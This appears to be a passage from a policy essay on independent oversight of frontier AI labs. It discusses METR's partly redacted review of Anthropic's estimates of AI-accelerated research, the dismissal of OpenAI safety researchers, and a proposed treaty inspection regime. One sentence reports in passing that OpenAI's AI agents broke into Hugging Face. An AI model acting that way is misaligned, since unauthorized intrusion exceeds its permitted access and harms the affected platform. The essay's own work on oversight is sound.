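Readers still learned that most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Readers could also see the part of the evidence based on a combined benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up and was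 confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

Readers could not check the main conclusion, because it rested partly on evidence that METR could only list by type. This included estimates of progress in algorithms, some intermediate measurements, and details of forecasts and of bottlenecks that might slow things down. To judge whether the acceleration would continue, readers had to trust METR about the most important evidence. They also could not learn how Anthropic divided its computers between safety and making models more capable. METR had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

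The exercise was still worthwhile. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Readers with only the public version could not have known how close the figure was to two.

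METR also criticized the company in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report on the same risks did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). But such an evaluator depends on companies' goodwill. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, and disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of its team, who declined. The terms of review also vary between projects. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed that whole review, but removed nothing from it.

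Members of parliament have had less access than METR. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the unredacted report in November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 because the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 and pointing out that information can be kept from the public and still be shared with a committee.

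Byrne has the stronger argument, provided that his committee can store the report safely. Anthropic has a fair reason not to publish it, but letting a dozen legislators read it in a locked room would not help a rival train a model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the company. Unlike a private company, a treaty organization could answer a subpoena by citing its immunity, so without a check of its own it would be less accountable than Anthropic is now.

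### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn much of what they know from staff, so staff need to know what they are allowed to say. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what the three had shared.

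The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' open letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), also warned that the company's messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

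Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because the evidence is the confidential material itself. OpenAI is entitled to punish someone who gives away secrets, and an evaluator's visit does not allow every employee to share whatever they like. But if people whose work included dealing with outsiders can lose their jobs over how they did it, cautious colleagues will say less to the next evaluator, whether or not OpenAI was justified. Constantin (2026) reported at the end of October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that twenty House Democrats had asked the company to protect whistleblowers, but such a request cannot settle which documents an engineer may share.

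### What a treaty could provide

A treaty could give inspectors the rights that METR had to negotiate. Suppose a shared developer has twelve members, and its council appoints six inspectors from six different states, each for a single five-year term. The council bars them from working for the developer or its contractors for some years afterward. The inspectors can enter every site, including data centers run by a member's companies, and can question anyone. No manager can cancel a check that has become awkward. The developer may ask the inspectors to remove passages from a public report, but the inspectors decide, and they must note every removal.

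The inspectors' access has to cover secrets that members supply. Otherwise the German case would repeat itself, and a government could keep an embarrassing document from the inspectors by claiming to have originated it. The treaty could require any state that brings a secret into the organization to let the inspectors read it there, though not publish it. Some governments would share less as a result, but having slightly fewer secrets is better than relying on ones that nobody independent may read.

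The inspectors could report to a committee of two legislators from each member state. For most purposes, the committee would need conclusions rather than methods. It should always learn when something has been left out, and roughly what, as METR's readers did.

Staff need a rule that they can understand without a lawyer. Under one such rule, telling an inspector anything about the organization's work would never breach confidentiality, as long as the conversation took place on approved premises or equipment. If OpenAI's staff had had this rule for METR, the argument over Korbak would probably have been short. If a manager dismissed someone within two years of their report to an inspector, the organization would have to prove that it had another reason. The same protection should apply when an employee's home government withdraws her clearance soon after she complains. The organization cannot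 reverse that decision, but it could keep paying her and move her to unclassified work while the inspectors investigate.

Whenever the organization kept a result secret, it would publish a line or two stating the type of harm it feared and the date when the restriction ends. A notice such as "Could help attack electricity grids; review in March 2031" would give an attacker almost no help. A yearly count of restricted results would also be useful. If they rose from 4 percent of all results to 30 percent in two years, legislators would know to ask why. The passages removed from inspection reports also need a release date, because the reasons for removing them can weaken over time. Anthropic's fear that METR's evidence would speed up its rivals is a serious concern in 2026 but would be a weak one by 2036.

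The treaty should also forbid anyone to classify information in order to hide misconduct. American rules already prohibit classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or error, or to prevent embarrassment. But the official who wants to hide a mistake usually decides how to classify the records of it, and can nearly always find something in them that really is sensitive. The ban would work only if the inspectors could publish an account of the misconduct without the sensitive details.

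### More readers, more leaks

Security officers will object that every inspector is another person who can talk, lose a laptop or take a bribe, and that inspectors are unusually attractive to spies because they see everything. The objection is more serious when fewer people already know the secret. Suppose each person who knows it has an independent 0.5 percent chance of leaking it in a year. A training method known to 40 engineers would have about an 18 percent chance of leaking, and adding six inspectors would raise that to 21 percent. For a working attack known to only three people, the same six inspectors would roughly triple the risk, from 1.5 to 4.4 percent.

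So not all inspectors should read everything. Two inspectors from different states could examine the attack, which would bring the risk to 2.5 percent, and they could do it on the developer's own machines without taking notes away. Often inspectors would not need to see the method. They could use the dates and the letters to check whether the developer warned software makers on time, and watch engineers rerun a test to check whether it really failed.

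Too little inspection can also cause leaks. An engineer who finds something badly wrong and has nobody cleared to tell must either keep quiet or go to a journalist, who has no secure storage and no reason to protect the rest of the file. Inspectors would give such engineers a safer place to go, though some people would still leak because they distrust the inspectors or want publicity. Having that safer option is probably worth an extra percentage point of risk that a secret shared by three people will leak.
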